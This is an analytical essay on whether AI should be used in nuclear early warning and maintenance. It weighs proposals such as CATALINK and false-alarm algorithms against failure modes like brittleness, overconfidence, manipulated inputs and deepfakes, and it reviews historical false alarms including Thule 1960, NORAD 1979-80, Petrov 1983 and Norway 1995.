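On 9 March 2022 the Indian Air Force accidentally fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, into Pakistan. It crashed near the city of Mian Channu and damaged civilian property, according to Scroll's *Accidental firing of missile into Pakistan caused loss of Rs 24 crore* (2023). *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) reports that the missile was unarmed and that Pakistan did not fire back.

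India changed its official explanation. Two days after the launch, the Defence Ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance (DW, *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*, 2022). In August the air force said that three officers had departed from standard procedures (Kadidal, 2022, for the defence publisher Janes) and dismissed all three.

A more specific account emerged in March 2024, after one of the officers challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court. The air force's court of inquiry examined 16 witnesses, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* (2024). The inquiry found that the missile's combat connectors were still attached to a junction box, and that the convoy commander had not made sure crews disconnected every missile on the launcher before it moved. Ul Hassan's *Real motives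 behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan* (2024) lists these findings, but it is an opinion piece that disputes India's motives.

The dismissed officer blamed two colleagues, claiming in his petition that they had overridden pop-up safety messages and ignored a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. Kazmi quotes the petition in a commentary for a Pakistani think tank. The officer was defending himself in court, so his claim needs corroboration.

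The obvious safeguard here would have been an interlock, a device that physically blocks one action until someone has completed another. It could have stopped the launcher from moving, or cut power to the firing circuit, while any connector remained attached. A simple electrical sensor can detect an attached connector without AI. If the officer's claim is true, the existing software had already detected the danger and people had overridden it, so they might well have overridden a more advanced warning too.

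### Keeping rivals in touch

A prompt message may stop the other side from mistaking an accident for an attack, though it cannot prevent the accident itself. Nearly a dozen hotlines now exist, according to the European Leadership Network's *ELN Policy Fellow Sahil Shah co-authored an op-ed in Foreign Policy magazine*, but some nuclear-armed states have no direct line to each other at any level. No hotline links more than two nuclear-armed states.

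CATALINK is a proposal to fill these gaps. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) describes a small device, the Puck, on which a leader would write a text message, and a second component, the Broker, which would choose a route for it. One route would be an always-on mesh network, in which many relays pass messages along on several frequencies so that the loss of some would not cut the connection. Messages would arrive within minutes. Governments would have to exchange encryption keys in person beforehand, and each state would build its own equipment from a public design, according to the institute's *About CATALINK*. The Swiss and German governments support the project, but nuclear-armed states still need to adopt it.

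CATALINK's published design contains no AI. The institute wants users to know what every line of code does, which would be impossible with a large trained model. It also mentions AI as a source of fake audio and video that could confuse leaders. The Federation of American Scientists, however, cites CATALINK as an example of a concept that AI for resilient communications might build on. The two positions are easiest to reconcile if AI stays outside the hotline. AI could look for flaws in the public code before anyone relied on it, or predict which relays needed repair.

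CATALINK would help less once a warning of attack had arrived. A president with perhaps seven minutes to decide could use most of them waiting for a reply, and a real attacker would also deny having launched. CATALINK would be more useful for reporting an accident like India's, or for explaining unusual military movements before anyone reacted to them. Even then, leaders might refuse to respond or might use the line for coercion, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Securing the Signal* lists among the threats to crisis channels.

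### Software that argues an alarm is false

*A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran 2019, War on the Rocks) also aims to prevent accidental war, but would put AI inside the warning process. It suggests an algorithm that would look for evidence that an alert was false and present that evidence to decision-makers. Sankaran thought that American warning was already so automated that more AI would only slightly improve its speed and quality, and that leaders needed more help with the fear of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

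Sankaran pointed to two officers who relied on instinct in 1983. Stanislav Petrov dismissed a Soviet satellite alarm, and the American general Leonard Perroots recommended against raising US readiness when some Soviet forces went on unusual alert. Sankaran proposed training an algorithm on past false alarms so that it could quickly test a new alarm, which might give such officers firmer grounds for restraint.

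This proposal does not meet the standard that errors be slow, visible and reversible. The algorithm would work under severe time pressure, and a leader who wrongly dismissed a real attack could not reverse the decision. The algorithm would never raise an alarm itself, but it might make an existing one more convincing. There have been few serious false alarms, so a new one could have a cause that the algorithm had never encountered. If the algorithm then found no sign of error, a president might treat that as confirmation of the attack.

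### Are the gains too small?

Critics can reply that upkeep is a minor part of nuclear danger. In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025) describes the worst case as an AI system that leads to nuclear war by warning of a non-existent attack. By comparison, the Defense Science Board concluded that the Minot transfer had harmed only confidence and careers.

An invented example illustrates this objection. Suppose accidents account for 5 per cent of the total risk of nuclear catastrophe, and mistaken use for the other 95 per cent. If AI halved the accident risk, the total would fall by 2.5 per cent. A warning tool that raised the risk of mistaken use by 3 per cent would more than cancel that reduction.

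But a state can use AI for maintenance without using it for warning, so the danger of AI in warning is no reason to refuse its benefits in maintenance. Accidents can also cause mistaken use. India's government told the Delhi High Court that its misfire of a BrahMos missile into Pakistan could have led to war, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* (2023). A report of an incoming missile from Pakistan's sensors would have been correct, and better sensors could not have shown that the launch was an accident. These points justify using AI in upkeep where it works better than a simpler fix, but they do not show that it would lower the overall risk by much.

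### How support tools could drift into decisions

The other objection is that tools introduced for support may spread to other uses. A maintenance model might begin by predicting which radars need repair. Warning officers would have good reason to want that prediction, since it could help them judge whether to believe an alarm. Planners might want similar predictions for missiles, to decide which ones to include in the president's options. Each step would be sensible, but a maintenance tool would end up influencing a launch decision without anyone having tested it for that purpose.

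Participants at the 2025 roundtable worried about this kind of spread. Entanglement makes the spread easier, because a model built for conventional forces could end up being used by nuclear ones. The federation's background paper added that AI might enter core nuclear systems by default, as ordinary computing came to depend on it.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes "firebreaks" in response, under which a tool could not move from support into a more sensitive role without a new review, new tests and new policy approval. The proposal is reasonable in principle, but a firebreak that existed only as a rule could erode as procedures did at Minot. Crews there gradually replaced strict procedures with quicker ones without adequate review above the wing level, and inspectors did not notice.

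Physical separation would be harder to erode, for example if maintenance software had no data link to warning centres or to the displays that leaders use. Warning officers would lose a fast source of information about faulty sensors, but a technician who had inspected the equipment could still tell them about faults. The 2025 participants noted that much of the American system is too old to run AI in operations yet, so engineers could build the separation in as they modernise it.

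## The case that AI adds new failures at the same moments

Few critics of AI in nuclear warning object to using it for maintenance. In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Dumbacher would let the US government use AI for cybersecurity, business processes and simple tasks such as making sure backup power comes on. But she would keep it out of early warning and nuclear command, where she thinks the danger of invented or falsified results outweighs any benefit.

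Most of the others object to haste more than to AI itself. Rautenbach, who thinks AI could make warning safer, sees the main danger in a "rushed integration" that ignores AI's technical limits. He recommends giving leaders more time to decide, for example by taking silo-based missiles off high alert. In an earlier report, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, called it imprudent for nuclear-armed states to rush into military AI. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) accepts that AI improves strategic warning but cautions that it also creates new vulnerabilities.

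Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, takes a position somewhere in between in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He thinks there may be no better case for the precautionary principle than AI in nuclear operations, but he wants detailed studies first, and prohibitions only where those studies find the combined effects too dangerous. Even Dumbacher's ban is conditional. She wants people to control early warning until engineers can stop AI from inventing results, and she would let software help confirm a launch.

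None of these critics gives a failure rate for AI in a warning system. They argue from how AI fails elsewhere, and their arguments suggest at least five ways it could fail in such a system.

### A launch unlike the training data

A classifier sorts each new object into one of the categories its engineers defined. Many classifiers assign the categories probabilities that add up to 100 per cent, so an object that belongs in none of them is still put in one.

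Suppose Russia tests a new type of missile during a crisis, from a site it has never used. The plume burns brighter and longer than any in the American records. The closest match is a large intercontinental missile, so the software labels the new missile as one, and the warning team reports high confidence in a threat. Radar would show that the missile was heading for a test range, but in Blair's timeline radar data arrive no earlier than minute 10, when the president is already on the phone.

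Rautenbach calls this weakness brittleness. He cites a program that reliably won Atari video games until researchers added one or two random pixels to the screen, and image classifiers that failed when someone rotated the object in the picture. Those examples date from 2019 or earlier. Newer models cope better with such changes, but they still have no records of a nuclear attack to learn from.

Training data can also mislead a model about familiar events. Rautenbach cites a program that Amazon built to filter job applications and trained on the résumés of past successful candidates. Most of them were men, and the program learned to prefer men. Likewise, a model that learned from analysts who had always treated one country's military exercises as suspicious could give too much weight to a routine exercise.

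Supporters can answer that fixed rules also fail in situations the programmer did not foresee. Engineers can also add a novelty test, which measures how much an input differs from the training examples and, if the difference is too large, sends it to the crew without a label. In the scenario above, the crew would see "unknown type" and judge the launch themselves, as they do now. That leaves them no worse off, provided they still get enough practice at judging launches without the software. But the test would probably flag a real attack as unusual too, so the crew would get the least help from the software in the situation where they most needed it.

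### Output that looks more certain than it is

In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, an opinion piece for the US Irregular Warfare Center, Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) imagine a senior official who receives an assessment that a launch is "94 percent probable" but cannot find out where the number came from.

An AI model could give a high probability of attack based on very thin evidence. Suppose a satellite picks up three faint heat sources through broken cloud. An experienced analyst might say it is too early to tell, but the model gives a 94 per cent probability of attack. The warning team has to report its confidence as none, medium or high, so it reports high, and nobody tells the president that cloud partly blocked the satellite's view.

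A 94 per cent figure is well calibrated if about 94 per cent of the events that receive it turn out to be what the model predicted. Engineers can check this for missile launches by comparing many past predictions with what happened, but they have no such record for nuclear attacks. They could therefore have grounds to trust a model's estimate that an object is a missile, but not its estimate that the missile is part of an attack.

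*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (SIPRI, 2025), a paper mainly about non-nuclear military systems, makes a similar distinction between puzzles, such as predicting where a ballistic missile will land, which AI handles well, and mysteries, such as what a government intends, which it handles poorly. The paper adds that the layout and wording of a system's output can lead a reader towards escalation even when the software recommends nothing.

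Engineers could make a model report its uncertainty by training several versions and showing how far their estimates differ, or by letting the software return "cannot tell". Either method might have preserved the doubt about the cloud. But agreement between versions trained on the same records proves little, and multi-model voting has the same weakness. It would be safer to limit the software to questions that the records can test, and leave the judgement about an attack to the commander of NORAD.

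### Reasoning that nobody can check in minutes

Imagine that five minutes after a suspected launch, a data-fusion program raises its assessment from medium to high, although no sensor has detected anything new. It does so because it gives great weight to an intelligence report that several Russian submarines have left port. The officer on duty sees only the new level, and the head of Strategic Command will brief the president in about four minutes.

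*Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, a German explainer from bidt, argues that staff would hardly ever have time to check an AI system's result and concludes that they "can only believe what the machine delivers."

Officers who distrust an opaque AI program may also ignore it when it is right. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) cites a former head of a Chinese research centre on cyberspace governance who expects opaque AI to create doubts about a system's decisions in an emergency. But Chinese experts disagree on the overall effect. Saalman also cites an academic at Dalian Maritime University who argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and misjudgement less likely.

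Crews cannot inspect the existing software in four minutes either, which weakens this objection. SIPRI concedes that even people who fully understand a system may lack the time to assess its output, and that armed forces faced this problem long before machine learning. The main advantage of fixed rules comes after an error, when engineers can trace the cause and correct it.

Nazir and Imtiaz offer a better argument for the older systems. They credit Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 to his knowledge of how the Soviet warning satellites worked and how they could fail. He did not need to trace how the system had calculated that night's warning. Officers could also learn a trained model's weak points, but they would need long experience of its mistakes, and each retraining might change those weak points.

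Software could quickly give officers a partial explanation by rerunning the assessment with one source removed at a time. In the submarine example, removing the intelligence report would return the assessment to medium. The officer would still not know how the model worked, but would know that the sensors had found nothing new, which is probably the most useful fact to have before the briefing.

### False or manipulated inputs

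A well-designed model can still give a wrong answer if someone tampers with its data. SIPRI describes machine-learning systems as particularly vulnerable to such attacks, and bidt warns that intruders could send false data to a warning system.

Suppose a third country wants to provoke a conflict between Washington and Moscow, and corrupts one of the outside sources that a data-fusion program uses. A satellite then detects an ambiguous flash. The false data seem to confirm an attack, so the program raises its estimate of the likelihood of one, and the officer sees an alarm that two sources appear to support.

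Each source added to a data fusion system is another place to insert false data, but it also gives a forger another set of readings to match, and older software is also vulnerable to false inputs. The effect depends on how engineers combine the sources. If any single source can raise the alarm level, each new one adds a risk of false warning. Each added requirement that sensors on separate networks agree makes forgery harder, though it may also delay the warning of a real attack.

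Manipulation by a major nuclear-armed rival seems more likely to cause a missed attack than a false alarm. Such a rival has little reason to convince the United States that an attack is under way, because the rival might be the target of the retaliation. If it were planning a real first strike, it would want to hide the missiles. A third party, however, might want to cause a false alarm.

### Deepfakes and AI-written intelligence

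Leaders use more than sensor data to judge a warning. Dumbacher writes that US officials trying to verify an attack might look at foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and foreign news. AI can distort all of these even if it isn't connected to NC3.

Suppose Russia tests a missile during a crisis. While warning teams are still assessing the launch, a deepfake (a convincing fake video made with AI) appears to show the Russian president announcing a strike. Three news sites report the video. An intelligence analyst uses a language model to summarise the coverage, and the summary presents the three reports as separate confirmation. The analyst's own president has already seen the video on a phone. The routine test now looks like the start of a war, even though every sensor has worked correctly.

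People have already made fakes of roughly this kind. Dumbacher cites a 2022 video in which President Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their weapons, and a 2023 fake in which Vladimir Putin seemed to announce full mobilisation. The Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes nuclear weapons why AI regulation can't wait* reports that someone imitated the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to seek information from his counterparts. Nazir and Imtiaz report that during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, social media users shared AI-generated audio of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert. They do not say that either government changed its nuclear readiness in response. These cases show that convincing fakes circulate in crises, but not that any has come close to causing a launch.

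More detailed nuclear scenarios remain hypothetical. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes three by a writer named Lin, in which AI contaminates intelligence and confuses signals between nuclear-armed states. It pairs them with an article by Polina Sinovets, who argues that a Russian disinformation campaign about a "dirty bomb" risked war between NATO and Russia in October 2022.

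Shanahan worries more about ordinary office use of language models than about dramatic fakes. US agencies are testing these models, and an AI-written summary could pass through several reports before it influenced a nuclear plan. By then, people might not know that AI had written it. He considers current models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. He also writes that there is no evidence that any state intends to put AI directly into NC3. That is hard to reconcile with Strategic Command's stated plan to use AI to speed up decision-making, which he quotes in the same article.

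AI could influence planners in a similar way through war games. Nazir and Imtiaz suggest that if a program recommended a pre-emptive strike in six out of ten simulations, planners might apply that number to a real crisis, although it came only from the simulations.

A deepfake cannot produce a missile plume or a radar echo, so sensor data would still contradict a fake report of a missile attack. Sensors would help much less against a fake about mobilisation, a dirty bomb or the purpose of a real launch. Dumbacher proposes that officials on emergency calls consider only verified, unaltered data, and that intelligence agencies label AI-generated material, as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency does. Shanahan also wants mandatory disclosure. Labels would help with official summaries, but Dumbacher acknowledges that a president may still believe a video on a phone over an intelligence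 assessment.

Fakes could also reach the warning process. bidt suggests that an intruder might use one to impersonate a superior officer in a conference about an alarm. Secure lines and identity checks should make this much harder than deceiving someone on an ordinary call.

Banning AI from warning systems would not stop fakes and AI-written summaries from coming in from outside those systems, and it might deprive officers of software that could help detect them. The danger from deepfakes is therefore a good reason to check where information comes from, but it does little to justify keeping AI away from infrared and radar data.

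### When a safeguard causes the accident

Each failure described so far has an identifiable cause that engineers could try to fix. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued more broadly that some systems are bound to have serious accidents eventually. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways the designers did not foresee, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow argued that adding a safety device can make matters worse because it is one more part that can interact with the others. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate installed as a safety feature came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

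The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this argument to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One of his examples was the bomber that the US Air Force kept in the air near its missile-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, in the 1960s. If commanders lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base or a communications link had failed. In January 1968, a bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed near the base with four nuclear weapons on board. None produced a nuclear explosion, but if one had, or if the plane had hit the radar, commanders could have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber at once, as they would expect to in an attack.

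Sagan later described three ways backups can reduce safety, and all three could apply to AI that interprets data from warning sensors. The first is a shared fault. Suppose a program uses satellite data to decide where a radar should look and how weak an echo to accept. A false satellite detection could then make the radar more likely to mistake noise for a missile. The officer would see two kinds of sensor agree, but the radar's result would depend partly on the satellite's, so dual phenomenology would lose much of its value.

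Suppose, as an invented example, that a certain kind of harmless event triggers a false warning from the satellites once in 1,000 times and, independently, from the radars once in 1,000 times. Both would be wrong once in a million times. If a program connecting them had a fault that caused false warnings from both once in 10,000 times, both would be wrong about 101 times in a million, roughly a hundred times as often. A program that made each sensor more accurate could therefore still make the whole system less safe if it introduced a shared fault like this one.

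Sagan's second problem is that people may take less care when they think someone or something else is checking. The third is that an organisation may use a new safeguard as a reason to take more risk. For example, a government that trusted its AI might allow a launch decision on infrared evidence alone, even though requiring other evidence as well is a better protection than the software.

Shanahan makes a similar argument about AI without using Perrow's or Sagan's theory. He expects small errors to spread between connected models, and thinks crisis pressure and automation bias could create "tightly coupled feedback loops" that distort what leaders see. He also argues that no current simulation can reproduce the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, so testing each model separately would not reveal every dangerous combination.

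Other researchers have replied to Perrow that some organisations run complex and dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, where crews train constantly and report mistakes. Perrow's theory also gives no accident rate, and taken literally it would count against using radar alongside satellites, which is almost certainly a good idea. The theory is more useful as a guide to design. An AI program that reads sensor data but cannot change sensor settings, and shows its output on a separate screen, has fewer ways to cause an accident than one that connects the sensors and sends a single result up the chain of command.

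### Limiting AI to questioning alarms

A stricter design, such as Sankaran's proposed algorithm, would let AI question an alarm that existing systems had raised but never raise one itself. Nazir and Imtiaz describe a related design, "default-to-delay", in which unusual inputs would slow the warning process. Either design would prevent an AI error from starting a false alarm, which would remove much of the case against using AI in warning.

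An AI filter that blocks false alarms also raises the risk of missing a real attack. Suppose the present system recognises 99 out of 100 real attacks, and an AI filter then blocks 80 per cent of false alarms but also 2 per cent of genuine warnings. Missed attacks would rise from one in 100 to about three. If the AI could only advise, and officers followed its advice half the time, missed attacks would rise to about two in 100, but false alarms would fall by only 40 per cent.

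The 2 per cent figure is the hardest to establish, because it would have to come from simulated attacks. A real attack would look very unusual, and a default-to-delay rule would treat that as a reason to wait. An attacker who understood the filter could also try to make a first strike resemble the events the filter usually dismisses.

Such a program could also make an alarm more credible by finding nothing wrong with it, as Sankaran's might. Under the same invented figures, it stays silent for 98 per cent of real attacks but only 20 per cent of false alarms. If those rates were accurate, an officer who knew them should treat its silence as evidence of a real attack and raise their estimate of the odds almost fivefold.

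After a missed warning, the United States could lose its silo-based missiles and the chance to move the president to safety, but its submarines at sea could still retaliate. Dumbacher therefore argues that the United States should put accuracy ahead of speed. A state less sure that it could retaliate would probably be less willing to accept a design that puts accuracy first.

Designers could limit the harm by letting the AI delay an alarm only until radar data arrived. In a real attack from Russia, the delay would take away perhaps ten minutes of preparation, but the president could still receive a warning before the warheads landed. A missile from a submarine close to the coast, however, might arrive before the delay ended.

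## Would AI have caught the false alarms on record?

Supporters and critics of AI in nuclear warning both cite past false alarms. Agahi sees alarms that began with technical failures as a reason to let AI look for faults, while Nazir and Imtiaz see Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 as a reason to leave judgement to people. Five alarms come up most often. Whether AI would have helped in each depends on which fact would have exposed the error and whether the warning system had that fact at the time.

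| Alarm | What went wrong | What exposed it | Fact an AI aid needed | Did the warning system hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule radar, October 1960 | Radar took echoes from the Moon for missiles | Officers' doubts | The Moon's position | No, but any almanac did |
| United States, November 1979 | Test data reached the live display | Satellites and radars showed no attack | The sensors' own readings | Yes |
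| United States, June 1980 | A faulty chip changed zeros to 2s | Sensors showed no attack, and command posts saw different numbers | The sensors' own readings | Yes |
| Soviet Union, September 1983 | Satellites took sunlight on cloud for missiles | Petrov's judgement, then the absence of any missiles | How sunlit cloud looked to the satellites | Probably not |
| Russia, January 1995 | Radar crews did not know about a research launch | The rocket flew away from Russia | Norway's launch notice | No, but another part of the government did |

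Declassified memos and official reviews cover the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 in detail, but accounts of the 1983 and 1995 alarms rely mainly on what participants said afterwards.

### Broken equipment and misplaced data

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that a simulated attack staff used for testing had entered the live display, and that the system had automatically sent it on to other command centres. His report is attached to a White House memo, *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979).

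Officers found the error because the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, received some readings directly from the sensors as well as through NORAD. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no attack. According to Brown, officers noticed inconsistencies within a minute and judged the alarm false in less than six minutes.

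Accounts differ on how far the US response went. Brown told Carter that no US nuclear forces had moved to a higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that missile crews went on higher alert and bomber crews went to their planes. The National Security Archive, an institute that publishes declassified records, headlined a later collection with the claim that NORAD concluded, eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles, that an attack was under way. That is hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six minutes, and Brown had an interest in reassuring the president.

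Relations with Moscow were already poor, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was a month away. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

An AI aid could have exposed this error by comparing the display with the sensor data, since the system had both. A fixed rule could have done the same without AI, by flagging any case where the display showed hundreds of missiles and no sensor had detected one.

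An AI program that relied only on NORAD's display might even have made the false alarm of 1979 more convincing, because the test scenario imitated an all-out attack. A model trained on simulated attacks, as Shaw and colleagues propose, might have classified the scenario as a real attack with unusually high confidence, because it resembled the training data.

The remedy was to move testing to a separate centre. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's audit office, puts the centre's cost at $16 million and concludes that this type of alarm should not recur. NORAD officials had recommended a separate test computer before the incident, according to the National Security Archive, but their request failed for lack of funds.

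A 46-cent chip caused the next serious alarm. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators to the Armed Services Committee, describes what happened. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. The display cleared, then showed missiles launched from Soviet territory. Soon afterwards, the Pentagon's display showed a different attack from submarines. NORAD, the supposed source of these warnings, had no sign of any launch.

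NORAD tested its communication links by constantly sending messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip replaced some zeros with 2s at random. Hart and Goldwater found that officers at every command post rejected the data within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow a pattern that an attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. Three days later, NORAD reproduced the error while looking for its cause, and bomber crews started their engines again.

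This is the best historical case for AI fault detection. A model trained on normal message traffic would probably have flagged a missile count that jumped at random. It could have done so without information about the cause, which engineers struggled to identify. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again in tests.

But simpler measures were enough here too. NORAD stopped using blank attack warnings as test messages and installed a screen that let its staff see, for the first time, what they were sending to others. It also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender attaches a short code calculated from the message's contents, and the receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. This check misses errors that enter before the sender calculates the code, so NORAD also added programs that traced each message through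 its preparation.

Hart and Goldwater saw "an air of confusion" after officers had decided the data were false, and asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that arrived just after a burst of bad data. An AI fault detector that correctly reported a broken link on 3 June could have encouraged them to dismiss a genuine warning a few minutes later. Such a program would be safer if it identified the faulty link and left the direct sensor readings on the screen.

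### Things the sensors had not met before

The radar at Thule, Greenland, was working when it raised a false alarm in October 1960. Only days after entering service, it picked up echoes from the rising Moon and reported a missile attack. Five months earlier, Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 spy plane. The National Security Archive's brief account says officers quickly understood the report was false, but doesn't say how many minutes it took. In the usual retelling, it helped that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting.

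A radar measures distance by timing how long a pulse takes to return. A pulse returns from the Moon in about 2.6 seconds, and from a missile 4,000 kilometres away in less than 0.03 seconds. If the radar has sent newer pulses in the meantime, its software can match the Moon's echo to one of those and calculate a distance that is far too short.

A trained classifier would have had little chance of learning to recognize the Moon's echoes in advance, because the radar was so new that it had almost no records of moonrise. A novelty test might have helped by marking the echoes as unlike any known missile. Once engineers understood the problem, they could calculate the Moon's position years ahead and write a rule to exclude its echoes.

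The false alarm of 3 October 1979 is less famous but is a better argument for data fusion. An American radar picked up a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how William Odom, the White House aide who later wrote a memo on the November alarm, took a call at four in the morning and wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought he had.

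NORAD already had much of the information it needed to identify the object. Its space centre catalogued human-made objects in orbit and predicted when they would fall. A program that checked each radar track against that catalogue might have matched the track to the object before anyone telephoned Odom. However, GAO found that the centre's computers were too weak to use the most accurate methods for most of the 4,000-plus objects it tracked, and the program's answer would have depended on the accuracy of the predicted orbit.

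### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely indicated one missile launch from the United States and then four more. They had detected sunlight reflecting off high cloud. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre south of Moscow, had to assess the warning and report it to his superiors.

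Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. According to a 2015 Union of Concerned Scientists review, quoted in an essay in The Generation, the satellite was working properly and procedure would have led him to report an attack. By his own account, he decided within about five minutes. He told the BBC in 2013 that he became certain only after 23 minutes, when no missiles had arrived.

Petrov's reasons for judging the warning false come from interviews he gave years later, mainly to the Washington Post in 1999 and the BBC. He said he expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and operators checking for visible signs of a launch had found none. And he had a feeling that the warning was wrong. These recollections are plausible and fairly consistent, but they don't show how much weight he gave each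 reason that night.

He made this decision at a very tense time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The KGB's main objective from 1981 was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech by Yuri Andropov, its chairman at the time (National Security Archive, 2018). By 1983 Andropov led the country. American intelligence advisers concluded in 1990 that the United States might inadvertently have put relations on a "hair trigger" in 1983 (The World, *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983*, 2015). The sincerity of the Soviet fear is still disputed. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) suggests that the documents support both real worry and bluster.

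It is also unclear how close the alarm came to causing a launch. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles. His superiors would have had to accept his report, and political leaders would have had to order retaliation. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would even consider using nuclear weapons on the basis of a single warning system, and that radars and other sources would have had to confirm the attack. Blair, by contrast, described the Soviet command of the time as geared to expect an attack and retaliate quickly.

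The Russian statement is probably right about the formal procedure, so the common claim that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is too strong. But Russia had a reason to present its controls as reliable, and the procedure doesn't show what frightened leaders would have done with a confident report of an attack. Petrov removed a serious danger, though nobody can now measure how large it was.

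People who read the case as evidence for human judgement can point to the computer's error. Petrov told the BBC that the system had rated the reliability of its warning as the highest possible. He overruled it using what he knew about how the United States would probably start a war and how far to trust a new satellite, which the system did not contain.

This reading has two weaknesses. Petrov's argument about numbers worked in 1983 but would be dangerous as a general rule, because Soviet leaders particularly feared a small strike aimed at them, which might have involved only a few missiles. The outcome also depended on who was on duty. Petrov believed his colleagues, who had more purely military training, might have passed the warning on.

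On the other reading, the satellites were poor at telling sunlight from a missile, and better software would have spared Petrov the decision. Engineers later reduced the problem by checking the warnings against a satellite in a different orbit. An AI program given the positions of the Sun and the satellite, and current cloud data, could in principle have predicted when glare was likely.

But the kind of AI matters a lot. A fault detector would probably have found nothing, since the satellite was not faulty. A classifier would have needed labelled examples of this type of glare, and the system had been in service for only about a year. Without them, it might have given the warning as high a confidence rating as the existing software did. The classifier would have been more useful afterwards, when engineers could use the recording to prevent a repeat.

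Both readings can be true. Petrov's judgement protected against an error the designers had failed to prevent, and better software could have prevented later errors. Neither reading shows that AI could have replaced him that night.

### Real launches that crews misread

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It was a research rocket sent to study the northern lights, but it was larger than those Norway had launched before, and its early path could have been that of a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. By most accounts, it took about eight minutes to establish that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

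Yeltsin's statement shows that the warning reached him, but it doesn't show that he came close to ordering a launch. The essay in The Generation therefore goes beyond the evidence when it claims that the alarm nearly led to a retaliatory strike. Relations with the West were also far better than in 1983, which presumably made it easier to wait.

The radar had correctly detected a rocket, but its crews had not received the advance notice of the launch that Norway had given Russia. Signature matching could have made matters worse, because the rocket looked more like a submarine-launched missile than like Norway's earlier research rockets.

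A language model could help by reading incoming diplomatic notices, picking out launch dates and sites, and sending them to warning centres days before a launch, when people had time to check its work. But it would first need access to the notices, and an office that could arrange that could also add the radar crews to the distribution list.

An American alarm shows where AI might contribute more. On the night of 14 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. A missile's early track is consistent with many possible targets, a range that officers call a threat fan. Officers convened a threat assessment conference because the fan for one of the missiles covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon (Odom, 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*).

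Odom remarked that launches from this area were "not unusual". Software that compared the track with past Soviet training launches could have shown officers this immediately, and more precise tracking could have narrowed the fan. Long recommends a similar use of past launch data. The weakness of relying on such data is that an enemy could begin a real attack from a place where it often trained. GAO judged that false alarms like this one could happen again because no system could cover every exception, but it considered the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable.

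### What the record leaves out

GAO's list of threat assessment conferences is a better guide to the causes of false alarms than the famous cases, because it covers a continuous period and does not depend on which alarms became well known. Of the five alarms on the list, from October 1979 to June 1980, one came from test data, two from the same faulty chip, and two from sensors that misread real objects. But the list covers only nine months in one country, and the two chip alarms had a single cause.

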